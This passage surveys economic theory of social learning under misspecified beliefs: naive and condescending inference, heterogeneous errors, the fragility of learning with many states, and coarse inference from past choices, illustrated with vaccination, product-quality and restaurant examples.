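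The type of error also affects when public information helps. Bohren uses the example of parents who see others refuse vaccinations and take each refusal as new evidence. A health authority would then need to act early, because changing their minds later would take much stronger or more frequent announcements. Once most parents vaccinate, the herd is likely to last without further announcements. If parents instead overestimate how much others copy, the authority has to keep making announcements to stop trust in vaccination from collapsing again.

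People can also be wrong about the quality of others' signals. Arieli and co-authors call someone condescending if she thinks that other people's private information is worse than it is. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) finds that mild condescension improves outcomes when people decide one after another. Too much condescension makes outcomes worse, and so does overrating others' information. A mildly condescending person relies more on her own signal, so people after her can learn more from what she does. A very condescending person mostly ignores what others do and loses the benefit of observing them. Naive inference is not a special case of condescension, because condescending people still know that others learn. But naive people can be condescending too, like those who gave their links a lower weight in Dasaratha and He's networks.

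### Mixtures of people, and small mistakes

Bohren assumes that all observers make the same mistake. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, allow people to differ in how they misread signals, other people's preferences or other people's reasoning. They take each combination of beliefs in which each person is certain of some state, and calculate whether the choices people would then see would, on average, strengthen or weaken each person's certainty. The calculation above is a simple case of this method.

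Bohren and Hauser find that differences in naivety help a group. Suppose 30 percent of people act alone and α is again 0.75. A wrong herd can then last only if observers think more than about 48 percent act alone. If they all think 55 percent do, the group may settle on the wrong option. If half of them think 40 percent do and the other half think 70, the average is still 55, but the group always learns the truth. The less naive half cannot stay certain of the wrong option, and once it starts choosing the better one, the more naive half takes those choices as strong evidence. A policymaker who knew only the average would therefore worry too much about wrong herds.

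In an earlier version of their paper, *Social Learning with Model Misspecification* (2018), Bohren and Hauser show that people who use different levels of level-k reasoning can become permanently certain of opposite states, even though they all see the same choices. They disagree because they interpret those choices differently, whereas the lasting disagreement in Dasaratha and He's segregated networks arose because people observed different neighbors.

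The same version shows that overreacting to signals can do damage in a group even if it is harmless to a person learning alone. Someone who counts every signal twice doubles all her log odds without changing their sign, so she still learns the truth on her own. When people who overreact like this watch one another choose among four actions, they respond especially strongly to choices that contradict the majority. If they overreact enough, they never settle. This is another reason cascades might keep breaking in a laboratory where participants rely heavily on their own signals.

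Fully naive inference fits this framework as long as a few people act alone and everyone chooses from a limited set of actions. The framework has only two states, so it doesn't cover Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin's results about quality differences.

Learning is also safer in general when there are two states. Bohren and Hauser prove that everyone learns the truth if everyone's understanding of the others is close enough to correct. They point out that Frick, Iijima and Ishii found the opposite in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (2020), where there are infinitely many states and tiny errors about other people can lead to beliefs that are far from the truth.

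A simplified example shows why the number of states matters. Suppose a product's quality can be any number from 0 to 10, and people buy it if its quality plus their own taste for it is above 5. Tastes vary around an average of 0, but everyone thinks the average is 0.1. If people are certain that the quality is 6, everyone with a taste above −1 buys. Because observers overestimate the average taste, they would expect this many buyers at a quality of 5.9, so they lower their estimate to 5.9. A few people then stop buying, and observers infer a quality of 5.8 from the number who still buy. The estimate keeps falling until it reaches 0, whatever the true quality is.

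If the quality could only be 0, 5 or 10, the same error would do no harm. People who were certain it was 5 would see a number of buyers that suggested 4.9, but 5 would still be the closest possible value. People in this model know that others learn and are wrong only about others' tastes, so naive inference is not a special case of the model. But the estimate goes wrong in the same way as in the investment example, because each round of choices reflects what people already believe, and observers treat a small discrepancy as new information about the world.

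### Learning from the record of past choices

Some observers overcount early signals and still reach the truth. In *Social Learning with Coarse Inference* (Guarino and Jehiel, 2013), people know how often, overall, each action occurs in each state, but they don't understand how an action depends on the actor's signal and on what she saw. They treat all earlier actions as independent draws from this overall pattern.

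When actions are fine-grained, the pattern tells observers exactly how much evidence each action contains. The first person's action is worth s₁ in log odds, the second's s₁ + s₂, the third's s₁ + s₂ + s₃, and so on. A coarse observer values each of these correctly, but she then adds them up as if they did not overlap. The fourth person therefore arrives at

(s₁) + (s₁ + s₂) + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + s₄ = 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

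A naive fourth person arrives at 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄. By the hundredth person, a coarse observer gives the first signal a weight of 99, while a naive observer gives it 2⁹⁸. The coarse observer's belief is then about as reliable as 75 pooled signals, and the naive observer's is about as reliable as three. In the earlier example with one signal of −1 followed by signals of +0.4, coarse observers favour the right state from the seventh person on, and naive observers never do.

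Both kinds of observer ignore the overlap between actions, but they value a single action differently. A naive observer takes a predecessor's stated confidence at face value, even though it is already inflated, so the inflation compounds from person to person. A coarse observer knows how often people who state that much confidence turn out to be right and discounts it accordingly.

This knowledge is less useful when people have only a few actions to choose from. If diners pick the better restaurant 90 percent of the time overall, a coarse observer treats each choice of A as 9-to-1 evidence that A is better. The observer therefore treats ten diners who chose A by copying one another as if they provided odds of more than three billion to one. Guarino and Jehiel find that with discrete actions, learning remains inefficient in the long run even if private signals can be arbitrarily strong.

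Coarse observers also need a source for their statistics. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), a survey of the theory behind the model, describes these statistics as pooled data on past behaviour from different situations. Third parties may pass them on to newcomers, or people may simplify the raw data to make learning easier. A regular visitor to a city could know how often its crowded restaurants have been good. Someone judging a new medicine or an unfamiliar investment has no such record and must work out what other people's choices mean from a theory of how they decide.
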